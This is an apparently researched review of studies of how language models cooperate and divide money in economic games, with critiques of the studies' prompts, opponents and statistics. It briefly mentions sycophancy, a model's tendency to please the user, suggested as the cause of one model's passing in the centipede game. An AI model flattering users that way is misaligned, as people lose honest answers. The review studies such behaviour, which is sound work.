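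In newer reasoning models, cooperation depends heavily on the partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had successive generations of models from three developers play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated in 42.9% to 56.8% of rounds, and cooperated more often with partners who played generously, had a good reputation or showed cooperative facial expressions. The newer models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, can all reason at length, and their choices depended more narrowly on the partner's strategy and reputation.

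Half of the scripted partners always rewarded cooperation, so cooperating with them was profitable and does not show concern for them. The last round is more revealing because no reward can follow it. In that round, some of the newer models kept cooperating and others systematically defected. de Melo and colleagues also ran a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The older models sometimes defected even in this game, while the newer ones almost always cooperated. Better reasoning seems to make a model's choices follow the payoffs more closely, which raises cooperation when cooperating earns more. But de Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations also differ in training data, scale and safety tuning.

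Models that reason do not always choose the profitable move. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a task in which agents lose nothing by helping each other and unconditional cooperation beats any attempt to trade. Even so, 39.3% of the private thoughts of OpenAI's o3 contained explicit reasoning in favour of defection, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. All three models can reason before they act, so the difference must come from something other than the ability to reason, such as what each developer's training rewarded.

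Models can also stop cooperating when they don't reason explicitly. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that, in tests without explicit reasoning, Llama 4 Scout always contributed to a public good when it saw no past play, but only about 70% of the time when it saw the longest history. The earlier Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 100%. Results in the trust game and one other game varied far more from run to run without reasoning than with it.

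### Low offers from GPT-5 mini

Araujo and Uhlig recorded the lowest offers from a new OpenAI model in their ultimatum experiments. They tested each model in 16 settings, varying the sum ($10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000), whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the responder was another AI or a person. They also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept as responder.

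| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The table runs almost exactly from the newest release, GPT-5 mini in August 2025, to the oldest. Only the last two rows are out of order, since Mistral's model dates from late 2023 and Llama 3.2 from September 2024. This order is weak evidence of a trend towards self-interest, because the six models come from five developers, and the only two from the same developer, the Llamas, differ more than twentyfold in size. The sample also contains no earlier GPT model, so we can't check whether GPT-5 mini offers less than its predecessor did.

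The order also doesn't follow reasoning ability. The distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller one trained on R1's answers, writes out its thinking at length but still offered more than Gemma, which doesn't write out its thinking. GPT-5 mini can reason too, but it would have had little room to do so if its 200-token limit included hidden reasoning.

The full-size DeepSeek-R1 comes closer to the predicted self-interest. In Polachek and colleagues' sessions, it almost always gave nothing as a dictator, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. However, their instructions recommended the minimum, and R1 gave 27.6% under Li and Shirado's instructions, which made no recommendation. Its reasoning did not always favour low offers. With 20 rupees to divide, it considered offering one, recalled that people often reject low offers, and began considering amounts from four to eight. A careful payoff-maximiser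 facing human responders would offer much more than the minimum, so good reasoning does not necessarily lead to low offers.

For each tenfold increase in the sum at stake, the offer fell by 13 percentage points in Llama 3.2, 9 in Llama 3.3 and about 5 in Mistral and DeepSeek. It rose by 6 points in Gemma and did not change significantly in GPT-5 mini.

The averages also depend on which answers Araujo and Uhlig kept. They discarded incomplete or inconsistent ones, such as those in which the two amounts did not add up to the total. Most models had to fit a written rationale and the amounts into 200 tokens, so a long answer could be cut off. The researchers began with 100 repetitions per setting and later settled on 50. Gemma's 1,600 usable offers imply 100 repetitions, and GPT-5 mini's 779 imply 50, with 21 answers lost. If the other models also ran 100 times per setting, Llama 3.2 lost a quarter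 of its answers and Mistral nearly a fifth. Averaging the remaining answers gives too little weight to settings where many failed, which matters most for a model such as Llama 3.2, whose offers depended heavily on the stake.

### Playing for itself and advising a person

Almost none of Llama 3.3's choices were close to its average of 44%. It gave away nearly everything when it played for itself, but recommended keeping most of the money when it advised a person. The next table shows the offers that Araujo and Uhlig's regressions imply for a $10 stake. A value above 100% is impossible in practice and comes from fitting straight lines to the data.

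| Who proposes, and to whom | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The model, to another AI | 102% | 7% |
| The model, to a person | 80% | 18% |
| A person whom the model advises, to an AI | 10% | 1% |
| A person whom the model advises, to another person | 25% | 3% |

Training chatbots to be helpful may explain both results. A user who asks for advice benefits from every dollar they keep, so a helpful chatbot recommends keeping more. A chatbot that plays for itself has no use for the money and loses nothing by giving it away. If this is right, neither number measures how selfish the model is, and the low offers reflect its attempt to raise the user's payoff.

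That explanation does not fully account for Llama 3.3 giving everything to another AI, since no person gains from it. In their original paper, Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training with human feedback over-corrects towards politeness. A revised abstract attributes the altruistic offers to the risk of rejection, and many of the rationales do present generosity as a way to make acceptance more likely. But as a responder, Llama 3.3 would accept 10% on average, so if it expected its partner to do the same, it had no need to offer nine times as much.

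The wording may account for part of the gap. The prompt begins "I need your help with an economic problem" when the model advises, but not when it plays for itself, and the word "economic" might prompt a textbook answer. The answer format could also confuse the model. The prompt describes $10 "to distribute" between the two players, while the required answer has one field for the amount to keep and another for the amount to distribute. A model that entered the whole $10 in the second field would look perfectly altruistic. But the advice prompts also use the word "distribute", so this confusion can't by itself explain why Llama's offers fell when it was advising.

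GPT-5 mini also recommended lower offers when it advised a person. Araujo and Uhlig assume that human responders refuse anything under 25%. On that assumption, a person who followed GPT-5 mini's advice when playing against another person would lose about 92% of the payoff they could have had. In one rationale, GPT-5 mini recommended offering 1% because a rational responder accepts any positive amount. This advice combines self-interest with a poor prediction of how people behave. When GPT-5 mini made offers to people on its own behalf, it offered more, but still usually less than 25%.

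### Five consumer chatbots with moderate offers

Gu repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, using the same four stakes and the same four combinations of players. All five offered between 30% and 47%, within the normal human range. None offered as little as GPT-5 mini or as much as the small Llama.

The two studies used similar prompts but tested quite different systems. Araujo and Uhlig list model versions and sizes, such as a compressed build of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, and ran every model on a consumer notebook except GPT-5 mini, which they queried through the API. Gu gives product names. "ChatGPT" could mean GPT-5 mini, a larger GPT-5 or another model, and Copilot is a Microsoft product that has run on OpenAI's models. If the answers came through the consumer apps, the developers' own system prompts would have preceded every question,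 and those prompts contain far more guidance on how to behave than Araujo and Uhlig's formatting instructions did.

The number of observations is also puzzling. Five models, four combinations of players, four stakes and ten repetitions make 800 offers, but Gu counts 6,832, or about 85 for every combination of model and setting. The responder count is even larger, at 8,532. Adding Araujo and Uhlig's data would not explain the difference, because their tables alone contain 7,829 offers. If each repetition produced several answers within one conversation, those answers are not independent, and the true uncertainty is larger than it would be for the same number of independent answers, though the averages could still be about right.

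Gu concludes that alignment training has moved chatbots towards human norms and that successive rounds of it lead them to behave as if they were human. Without a comparison of older and newer versions of the same product, this is only a conjecture. The smaller models in the original study differ from commercial chatbots in size and purpose as well as in training, and GPT-5 mini was itself a recent commercial model. The replication does show that offers below 10% are not typical of recent chatbots.

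It does not show that those chatbots care about equality. They offered people 4 to 25 percentage points more than they offered AI players, but a self-interested proposer who expected people to refuse low offers would do the same. Gu calculates that they gave up 25% to 63% of the feasible payoff, but caution could explain the lower end of that range. If responders refuse anything under 25%, a proposer can keep at most 75%. A proposer who doesn't know the exact threshold and offers 44% to be safe keeps 56%, which is about a quarter less.

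## The view that each developer's models move in their own direction

On this view, each developer's training produces its own tendencies, so one company's models can become more cooperative while another's become less so. The main evidence comes from Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's, while Anthropic's largest models all cooperated about 70% of the time.

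The models differed much less in other respects than in cooperation. For cooperation, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 0.5, calculated from the 25 published averages. Affonso reports 0.06 for games in which players gain by coordinating their choices and 0.11 for games that test how many steps ahead a player thinks.

### Two experiments with different opponents

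Affonso ran two experiments. In one, 16 models, most of them small, played against one another, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. In the other, nine larger and more capable frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination.

A fixed strategy is a simple program. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. Other programs always cooperate, always defect or choose at random.

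Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the number of rounds and listed every earlier move and payoff. The options were labeled with neutral letters such as J and F instead of names like "cooperate". The letters changed at random between trials, and their order changed at random between rounds, so a preference for one letter or for the first option can't explain the results. Every model ran at a temperature of 1.0 without a system prompt.

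Because the labels were randomised, a model that did not understand the game would pick the cooperative option about half the time. GPT-5 Nano picked it in 1.5% of rounds, so it must have reliably worked out which option was defection.

### The series within each size class

OpenAI's figure falls from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Affonso describes this as a change across four model generations, but nano is a smaller tier than mini, and GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano belong to the same generation. The next table separates the tiers and lists the models in order of release.

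| Developer and tier | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Haiku | Claude 4.5 39.8% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
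| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

Cooperation declined within both of OpenAI's small tiers, mini and nano. Among the mini models alone, it fell 44 percentage points, compared with 48.8 in the headline figure. But size also matters, since GPT-4.1 nano cooperated 23 points less than GPT-4.1 mini in the same experiment.

Among OpenAI's full-size models, by contrast, GPT-5.3 cooperated much less than GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.4 then reversed most of that drop. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 overlap widely (45% to 62% and 40% to 57%), so it isn't clear that GPT-5.4 is less cooperative than GPT-4.1.

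Google's rise from 8.3% to 56.8% was among its Flash models, and it stops at Gemini 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the study, cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. So both OpenAI and Google have one tier that moved steadily in one direction and another that didn't. Even the steady series are short enough that their order could be due to chance, since three unrelated numbers would fall in descending order one time in six.

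Anthropic's models look stable, changing by only one or two points between versions. However, each comparison covers a single step, from 4.5 to 4.6, and Anthropic released all four models within about five months, while the OpenAI mini series covers more than a year. A longer Anthropic series might have shown larger changes.

GPT-5 Mini defected in 93.7% of rounds, 1.9 times as often as GPT-4o Mini, which defected in 49.7%. Cooperation fell eightfold, from 50.3% to 6.3%. Affonso warns that an organisation upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more frequently, but this can't be right, because no model can defect in more than 100% of rounds. The 33 probably comes from dividing GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate by GPT-5 Nano's.

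An eightfold fall is still a large change for a user who relied on the older model to cooperate. The fall is also consistent with the low ultimatum offers Araujo and Uhlig recorded from GPT-5 mini.

### Which games and settings the averages cover

Affonso says the cooperation averages cover ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill split equally, and a game about whether to visit a crowded bar. But the prisoner's dilemma dominates the averages, because each version has 13 fixed strategies as opponents, while most of the other games have only three generic ones. Even if all ten games were included, the four prisoner's dilemmas would supply 52 of the 70 combinations of game and fixed strategy.

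The published counts suggest that the averages cover fewer than ten games. The reciprocity table contains exactly nine pairs of consecutive rounds for every trial in the cooperation table, so every trial lasted ten rounds. The bar game lasted twenty rounds, so the averages can't include it. The reciprocity table also classifies each of the opponent's moves as either cooperation or defection. This is simple in the prisoner's dilemma, but Affonso does not explain how it would work in a public goods game where players contribute anything from 0 to 10 tokens. The headline series is therefore best read as covering the repeated prisoner's dilemma, perhaps with a few other games.

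Two of the four prisoner's dilemmas are also unusual because players who take turns defecting earn at least as much as players who always cooperate. In the standard version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. The "harsh" version raises the lone defector's payoff to 7, so taking turns averages 3.5 points per round, compared with 3 for constant cooperation. In the "medium" version, the payoff is 6, and taking turns earns the same as cooperating. A low cooperation rate in these two versions therefore does not necessarily mean that the pair did badly.

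Part of the gap between GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.4 could come from their reasoning settings. Affonso lists all eight OpenAI models as non-thinking, with the standard limit of 4,096 output tokens, although GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano are reasoning models. The paper does not report any setting for reasoning effort. If none was set, the API would have applied a default, which can differ between models, so GPT-5 Nano may have reasoned before every move while GPT-5.4 did not.

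The amount given in dictator games would be a more direct measure of social preferences. The 38 games include the dictator and ultimatum games, and the public dataset has a column for the share offered. But the supplement's tables do not break down these offers by model, and the paper's claims about generations are based only on cooperation.

### Different rules behind similar averages

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same average but behaved quite differently in the last round. A player who cares only about points should defect then, because the other player can no longer retaliate. According to Affonso, people typically cooperate in the final round 10% to 20% of the time.

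| Model | Average | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |

Sonnet's last-round cooperation rose by 27 percentage points between versions, while its average cooperation rose by less than 2. The last-round change is large, even though this developer's models look the most stable on the headline measure. De Melo and colleagues found a similar split among newer models in their last round.

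Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until the last round, when it always defected. Against an opponent who cooperates in all ten rounds of the standard game, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points, as does the opponent. A player who defects only in the last round earns 32 and leaves the opponent with 27. The first player's cooperation rate is 100% and the second's is 90%, so the average cooperation rate barely reflects the difference in strategy.

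Affonso interprets the Claude pattern as "terminal-value cooperation", meaning that the model treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself. The last round of the standard game illustrates what that could mean. If a player expects its opponent to cooperate, defecting earns it 5 points instead of 3 but leaves the opponent with 0 instead of 3. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, defecting scores 5 − 5β and cooperating scores 3, so a player with β above 0.4 cooperates. If the same player expects defection, cooperating would leave it with nothing and 5 points behind, so it defects.

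Inequality aversion therefore predicts that a model will cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, even at the end of the game. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this rule over the whole game, cooperating in 92.8% of rounds after the opponent cooperated and in 4.5% of rounds after the opponent defected. A player who wanted to maximise the combined payoff would also cooperate with a defector, because the total would then be 5 points instead of 2.

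But a simpler explanation would be that the model copies its opponent's last move and ignores the number of rounds left. One way to test this is to compare a game of known length with one that could continue after any round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) makes this comparison, but only with Qwen 2.5, a family of models from Alibaba.

Models with similar average cooperation rates can also respond differently to defection. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 36.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7%, but after a defection, DeepSeek-R1 cooperated in 22.8% of rounds and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 0.4%. An opponent who defected once by mistake could often restore cooperation with DeepSeek-R1 but almost never with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

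### How opponents change a model's average

Anthropic's Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time on average, compared with about 70% for Sonnet and Opus. Differences in their opponents may explain part of that gap. Over ten rounds, a model that plays tit-for-tat cooperates in every round against an opponent who always cooperates, but only in the first against one who always defects. Against a mix of these two types, the same rule would produce an average of 55% if half the opponents were cooperators, but 32.5% if only a quarter were.

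The small models played against one another, including several that hardly ever cooperated, while the frontier models played only against fixed strategies. Opponents may also have varied within the small-model experiment. The number of trials per model falls from 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 1,529 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, in steps of about 200. That is close to the 190 trials that two models would play against each other, with five trials in each of 38 games. Each pairing therefore seems to have been counted for only one of its two models. If so, the averages for GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano include different sets of opponents.

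The reciprocity table allows a rough correction. It gives each model's cooperation rate after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected, along with the number of rounds of each kind. The unweighted average of the two rates estimates how often the model would cooperate, after the first round, with opponents who cooperated half the time.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Opponent's actual cooperation | Estimate at 50% |
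|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 56% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 62.9% | 5.6% | 52% | 34% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 32% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 68% | 37% |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | 53% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 66% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% | 27% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 11.1% | 39% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 62% | 42% |
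| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 67% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 52% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% | 49% |

The gap between Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 shrinks from 32 percentage points to 12, and the drop from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro shrinks from about 20 points to less than 9. The trends in OpenAI's mini models and Google's Flash models remain, so a change of opponents can't explain them.

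This correction removes any differences between the opponents themselves, but it also removes the effect of the model's own play on them. Many opponents respond to the model, so a model that defects more will also see more defection in return. GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.6 both played only against fixed strategies, but their opponents cooperated 53% and 72% of the time, respectively. The correction also assumes that a model would respond to the last move in the same way against different players. A more direct approach is to change the mix of players deliberately, as Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) does by placing newer models in four different populations for a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

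Missing trials add some uncertainty. Each frontier model should have had the same number of cooperation trials, one for every combination, but the counts ranged from 56 to 90. Affonso reports that fewer than 1% of answers were unreadable, which is too few to explain the difference. If the missing trials mostly involved uncooperative opponents, a reciprocating model's average would be too high.

Affonso calls the developer's identity the dominant predictor of cooperation. Among the 20 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the developer accounts for about 36% of the variance in the published averages, so most of the variation is between models from the same developer. Which of the two experiments a model took part in accounts for slightly more, about 38%, though the experiments differ in several ways, including model size and opponents.

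### Other games and later models

The dictator game results from Polachek and colleagues fit this view, since gifts fell from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 but rose from Google's older version to its newer one. Ultimatum offers, however, rose for both developers. Whether different developers' models move in the same direction can therefore depend on the game, even when the same models play both.

Polachek and colleagues' results also suggest that the consistency of Anthropic's models may not extend beyond repeated games. In ultimatum games for sums up to 20,000 rupees, a model labelled Opus 4.1 offered 20% on average and Sonnet 4.5 offered 37%. If the first model was Opus 4.5, as its API identifier implies, the two models' cooperation rates differed by only about a percentage point in Affonso's study. The instructions recommended low offers, so the gap in offers may reflect how readily each model follows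 advice.

Llama 3.3 70B varies even more between games. In Affonso's study it cooperated 19.9% of the time, and slightly more often after a defection than after cooperation. Yet its average on the trust measure, 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, was higher than any other developer's average. It also contributed the most generously in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game. A developer's models may therefore cooperate little in a prisoner's dilemma but give generously in other games.

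OpenAI's recent models moved in another direction in the centipede game. Two players alternate turns, and on each turn a player either passes or ends the game by taking the larger share of a growing sum. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), GPT-5.1 passed every time in one version of the game and rarely took the money before the second half of the other. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the money from the third decision onwards. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have corrected the earlier model's sycophancy, its tendency to please the user, but does not test this.

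Cooperation thus fell between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, whereas Affonso found that it rose between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Both findings could be true, since they involve different starting versions and different games, but they make it hard to identify a single direction for OpenAI's models.

Some evidence suggests that different developers' models are moving in the same direction. *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round social dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled. In Li and Shirado's single-round games, by contrast, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated. If recent models from several developers defect in this setting, the view that chatbots have become more self-interested fits the change better than the view that each developer's models move in their own direction.

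Affonso's repeated games are consistent with this. All four frontier Claude models cooperated in the first round of every trial, but early cooperation can benefit a player when nine more rounds follow. Their last-round cooperation is harder to explain by self-interest, but it comes after nine rounds with the same player. A model might continue an established pattern of cooperation but not cooperate with a stranger it will never meet again.

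Researchers from King's College London and the University of Oxford also found clear differences between developers' models in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*. The tournaments included more than 30,000 decisions by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Differences at one point in time support the claim that developers matter, but they do not show that each developer's later releases will keep moving in the same direction.

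No published study appears to have repeated Affonso's games on models released after April 2026, so the series ends with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Claude 4.6 models, all of which have successors.

### Training as an explanation

Affonso suggests that models learn competitive play from the logic and mathematics in their training text, which is similar across developers, and cooperation from post-training, which differs. Anthropic uses constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. On this hypothesis, the principles make Claude models more cooperative and more consistent than models trained mainly on human ratings.

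The wording of the models' explanations fits the idea. Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words, compared with 1.4 times for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. But a model that has chosen to cooperate is likely to mention fairness when it explains the choice, whatever caused it, so the explanations add little independent evidence about training.

Affonso also tested whether models from the same developer explain their moves in similar language. Anthropic's models did, but each of OpenAI's models was closer to another developer's models than to OpenAI's own. Across all developers, the measure of separation was 0.001, where 1 would mean perfectly distinct groups, so the method found a recognisable Anthropic style but little evidence of a distinct style for any other developer.

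The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain the differences between models from the same company. Haiku 4.5 cooperated about as often as GPT-4.1 Mini, even though Anthropic presumably used much the same principles for Haiku as for Opus. Some of the gap between Haiku and Opus comes from their opponents, but about 12 points remain after the rough correction. OpenAI's full-size models changed by 25 points between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Something other than the broad training method must have changed, such as the training data, the weight given to particular goals or the default reasoning setting.

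Affonso acknowledges that observational data can't identify the cause. A developer could test the hypothesis by giving two copies of one pretrained model different post-training and having both play the same opponents.

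## Whether identical prompts measure the same thing in two versions

Researchers who compare two versions of a chatbot usually send both the same prompt. If the instructions, the sum of money and the settings are identical, only the model can have caused a systematic difference in the answers. A fixed prompt can also show that the answers have not changed. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o played Mei and colleagues' games. It gave $50 every time as dictator and would accept $1 every time as responder, which were also GPT-4's most common answers.

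Two versions of a chatbot can treat the same prompt as different tasks. Suppose a prompt asks how to divide $100 with a stranger. A chatbot might treat it as a request for advice, where the helpful answer may be to keep nearly everything. It might also treat it as an invitation to play a role, a textbook exercise where the answer is to give nothing, or a test of good conduct where giving half is the safe answer. A new version may give less only because it treats the prompt as an exercise and the old version did not, even if both put the same weight on the other player's payoff.

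### A change that depends on the wording

The figures in this table are invented. They show the average gift out of $100 from two versions under two wordings of the same dictator game.

| Version | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $50 | $30 | $40.00 |
| New | $40 | $45 | $42.50 |
| Change | −$10 | +$15 | +$2.50 |

A researcher who used only wording 1 would report that the new version is less generous, and one who used only wording 2 would report that it is more generous. Averaging the two results gives a small rise, which hides two larger changes in opposite directions.

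This problem arises only when the wording affects the two versions differently, which statisticians call an interaction. Here the interaction is the difference between the two changes, or $25. If wording 2 had lowered both versions' gifts by $20, either wording would show the same change between versions.

The size and direction of the average change also depend on how much weight each wording gets. If a share w of all prompts resembles wording 1, the average change is 15 − 25w dollars, which is positive when w is below 60%, zero at 60%, and negative above 60%.

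### Ten wordings and eight system prompts

Einwiller and colleagues measured how much prompts matter within a single version. They wrote ten neutral wordings of the dictator game by hand and ran each ten times, which gave up to 100 answers per model in each setting. The standard task was to divide $10 under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, with eight variants of each.

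One of the eight system prompts was empty, three were very short, and four were long prompts written for DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The short ones made little difference, except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3 70B noticeably more generous, and Grok's did the same for the last three. Claude's long prompt had no significant effect, so length alone can't explain the shifts. (The paper is inconsistent about Llama, which it also lists among the models that did not respond significantly to system prompts.)

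Much smaller changes to the prompt also affected the results. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", though both are the same currency. It also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller share of larger sums. Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split throughout.

The study includes eight models, but only one from each developer, so it measures the effects of prompts rather than change over time. It does give a reason to expect the same wording to affect versions differently. If "BTC" changes Gemini's gifts but not Claude's, it may also have different effects on Gemini 2.0 Flash and its successor.

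### The same game as advice, a role or a currency sale

Cook and colleagues varied the wording for models that can be compared more directly, including Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. In their dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If B rejects the offer, A keeps everything, so a self-interested A offers nothing. They described the game in three ways:

- The direct wording says that a pot "must be divided between us" and asks how much the model will offer "to me".
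- The role wording describes Players A and B and then adds "You are Player A."
- The advice wording asks the model to help Player A decide, and adds that A wants the highest possible number of points.

Half the prompts also asked for a rationale. The following table gives the offers that Cook and colleagues' regressions imply, as percentages of the pot.

| Wording | Small 3.1 | Small 3.2 | Change |
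|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.8% | 5.7% | +4.9 |
| Direct | 15.9% | 29.2% | +13.3 |
| Role | 43.7% | 51.2% | +7.5 |
| Advice, with a rationale | 7.2% | 3.6% | −3.6 |
| Direct, with a rationale | 22.3% | 27.1% | +4.8 |
| Role, with a rationale | 50.1% | 49.1% | −1.0 |

When the prompt does not ask for a rationale, the newer version offers more than the older one under all three wordings, by 5 to 13 percentage points. Asking for a rationale raises the older version's offers by about 6 points and lowers the newer one's by 2, which removes most of the difference and reverses it under two of the wordings. Both reversals are small and depend on the regression's assumption that asking for a rationale has the same effect under each wording. Changing the wording moves either version's offer by more than 40 points, several times as much as changing the version does.

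The low offers under the advice wording are unsurprising, because the prompt states what Player A wants. Araujo and Uhlig found a similar drop when Llama 3.3 advised a person. The low offers under the direct wording are harder to explain. The user is the recipient there, so simply pleasing the user would mean offering a lot, yet both Mistral versions offered less than they did as Player A. Llama 4 Scout offered nearly half under both wordings, while the larger Llama 4 Maverick offered about 20% under the direct wording and almost nothing as Player A.

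Cook and colleagues then estimated Fehr–Schmidt parameters, but they swap the usual letters and report logarithms. In the notation used earlier, where β is the penalty for being ahead, the estimates of β are 1.5 for Small 3.1 and 2.3 for Small 3.2. Among the models with estimates, only Llama 4 Maverick falls below the 0.5 needed for an even split. Cook and colleagues cite values between 0.4 and 0.5 for both penalties in people, and conclude that most of these models dislike inequality more than people do.

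That conclusion seems to apply to only one of the wordings. Together with the estimated random error, the parameters imply average offers of about 43% from Small 3.1 and 49% from Small 3.2, which are close to the offers under the role wording but well above those under the other wordings. The advice wording produced offers of 1% and 6%, which would require a β below 0.5 in both versions. A utility function fitted to one wording can therefore make a model look strongly averse to inequality when one fitted to another wording would make it look self-interested.

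Cook and colleagues also disguised the game, which they call prompt masking. In one disguise, the user can exchange Japanese yen at full value through a currency service or offer them to a friend or acquaintance at a discount. In another, a landlord can offer a tenant a lower rent. The discount replaces the gift, and a self-interested seller or landlord would offer none.

Phi 4 and its two reasoning variants, all the same size, show how much the disguise can matter. The figures below are regression estimates for small sums when the prompt doesn't ask for a rationale.

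| Wording | Phi 4 | Phi 4 Reasoning | Phi 4 Reasoning Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 52% | 30% | 35% |
| Direct | 54% | 36% | 34% |
| Role | 45% | 44% | 47% |
| Yen sale | 53% | 16% | 13% |
| Yen sale, first-person variant | 37% | 31% | 24% |
| Rent, first variant | 16% | 23% | 26% |
| Rent, second variant | 6% | 23% | 28% |

The reasoning variants look much more self-interested than the ordinary model with the yen sale, as expected from Li and Shirado's results, but more generous with the rent reduction. The role wording produces hardly any difference. This is a real case of the reversal in the invented example, and differences in model size can't explain it. A researcher who tested only the yen sale could have reported that reasoning training cut generosity by about 40 percentage points.

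The disguises lowered most models' offers. Offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero in the currency-exchange version and in another version about a foreign-exchange trader. Offers from OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, fell from 53% to 39% in the yen sale when the model gave no rationale. But Cook and colleagues found these wordings through substantial trial and error, so the drop does not show how much an ordinary paraphrase would change an offer.

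The disguised prompts also match the original game's arithmetic more closely than its social situation. A dictator divides a windfall, while someone selling yen already owns them. People might well give less in the second case too, without having become more selfish. One of the rent prompts is written from the tenant's side and asks how large a reduction the landlord will offer. The answer is a forecast of someone else's behaviour, and a model could change that forecast without changing how much it would give.

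### When the model recognises the experiment

Economics courses commonly teach dictator and ultimatum games, and language models learn from text that describes them. Cook and colleagues found signs in the models' written reasoning that recent models draw on this literature. They warn that such a model may answer like an economics student who knows the expected result. Masking seems to work partly by steering the model away from that knowledge, though Cook and colleagues do not try to separate the effects of knowledge and preference.

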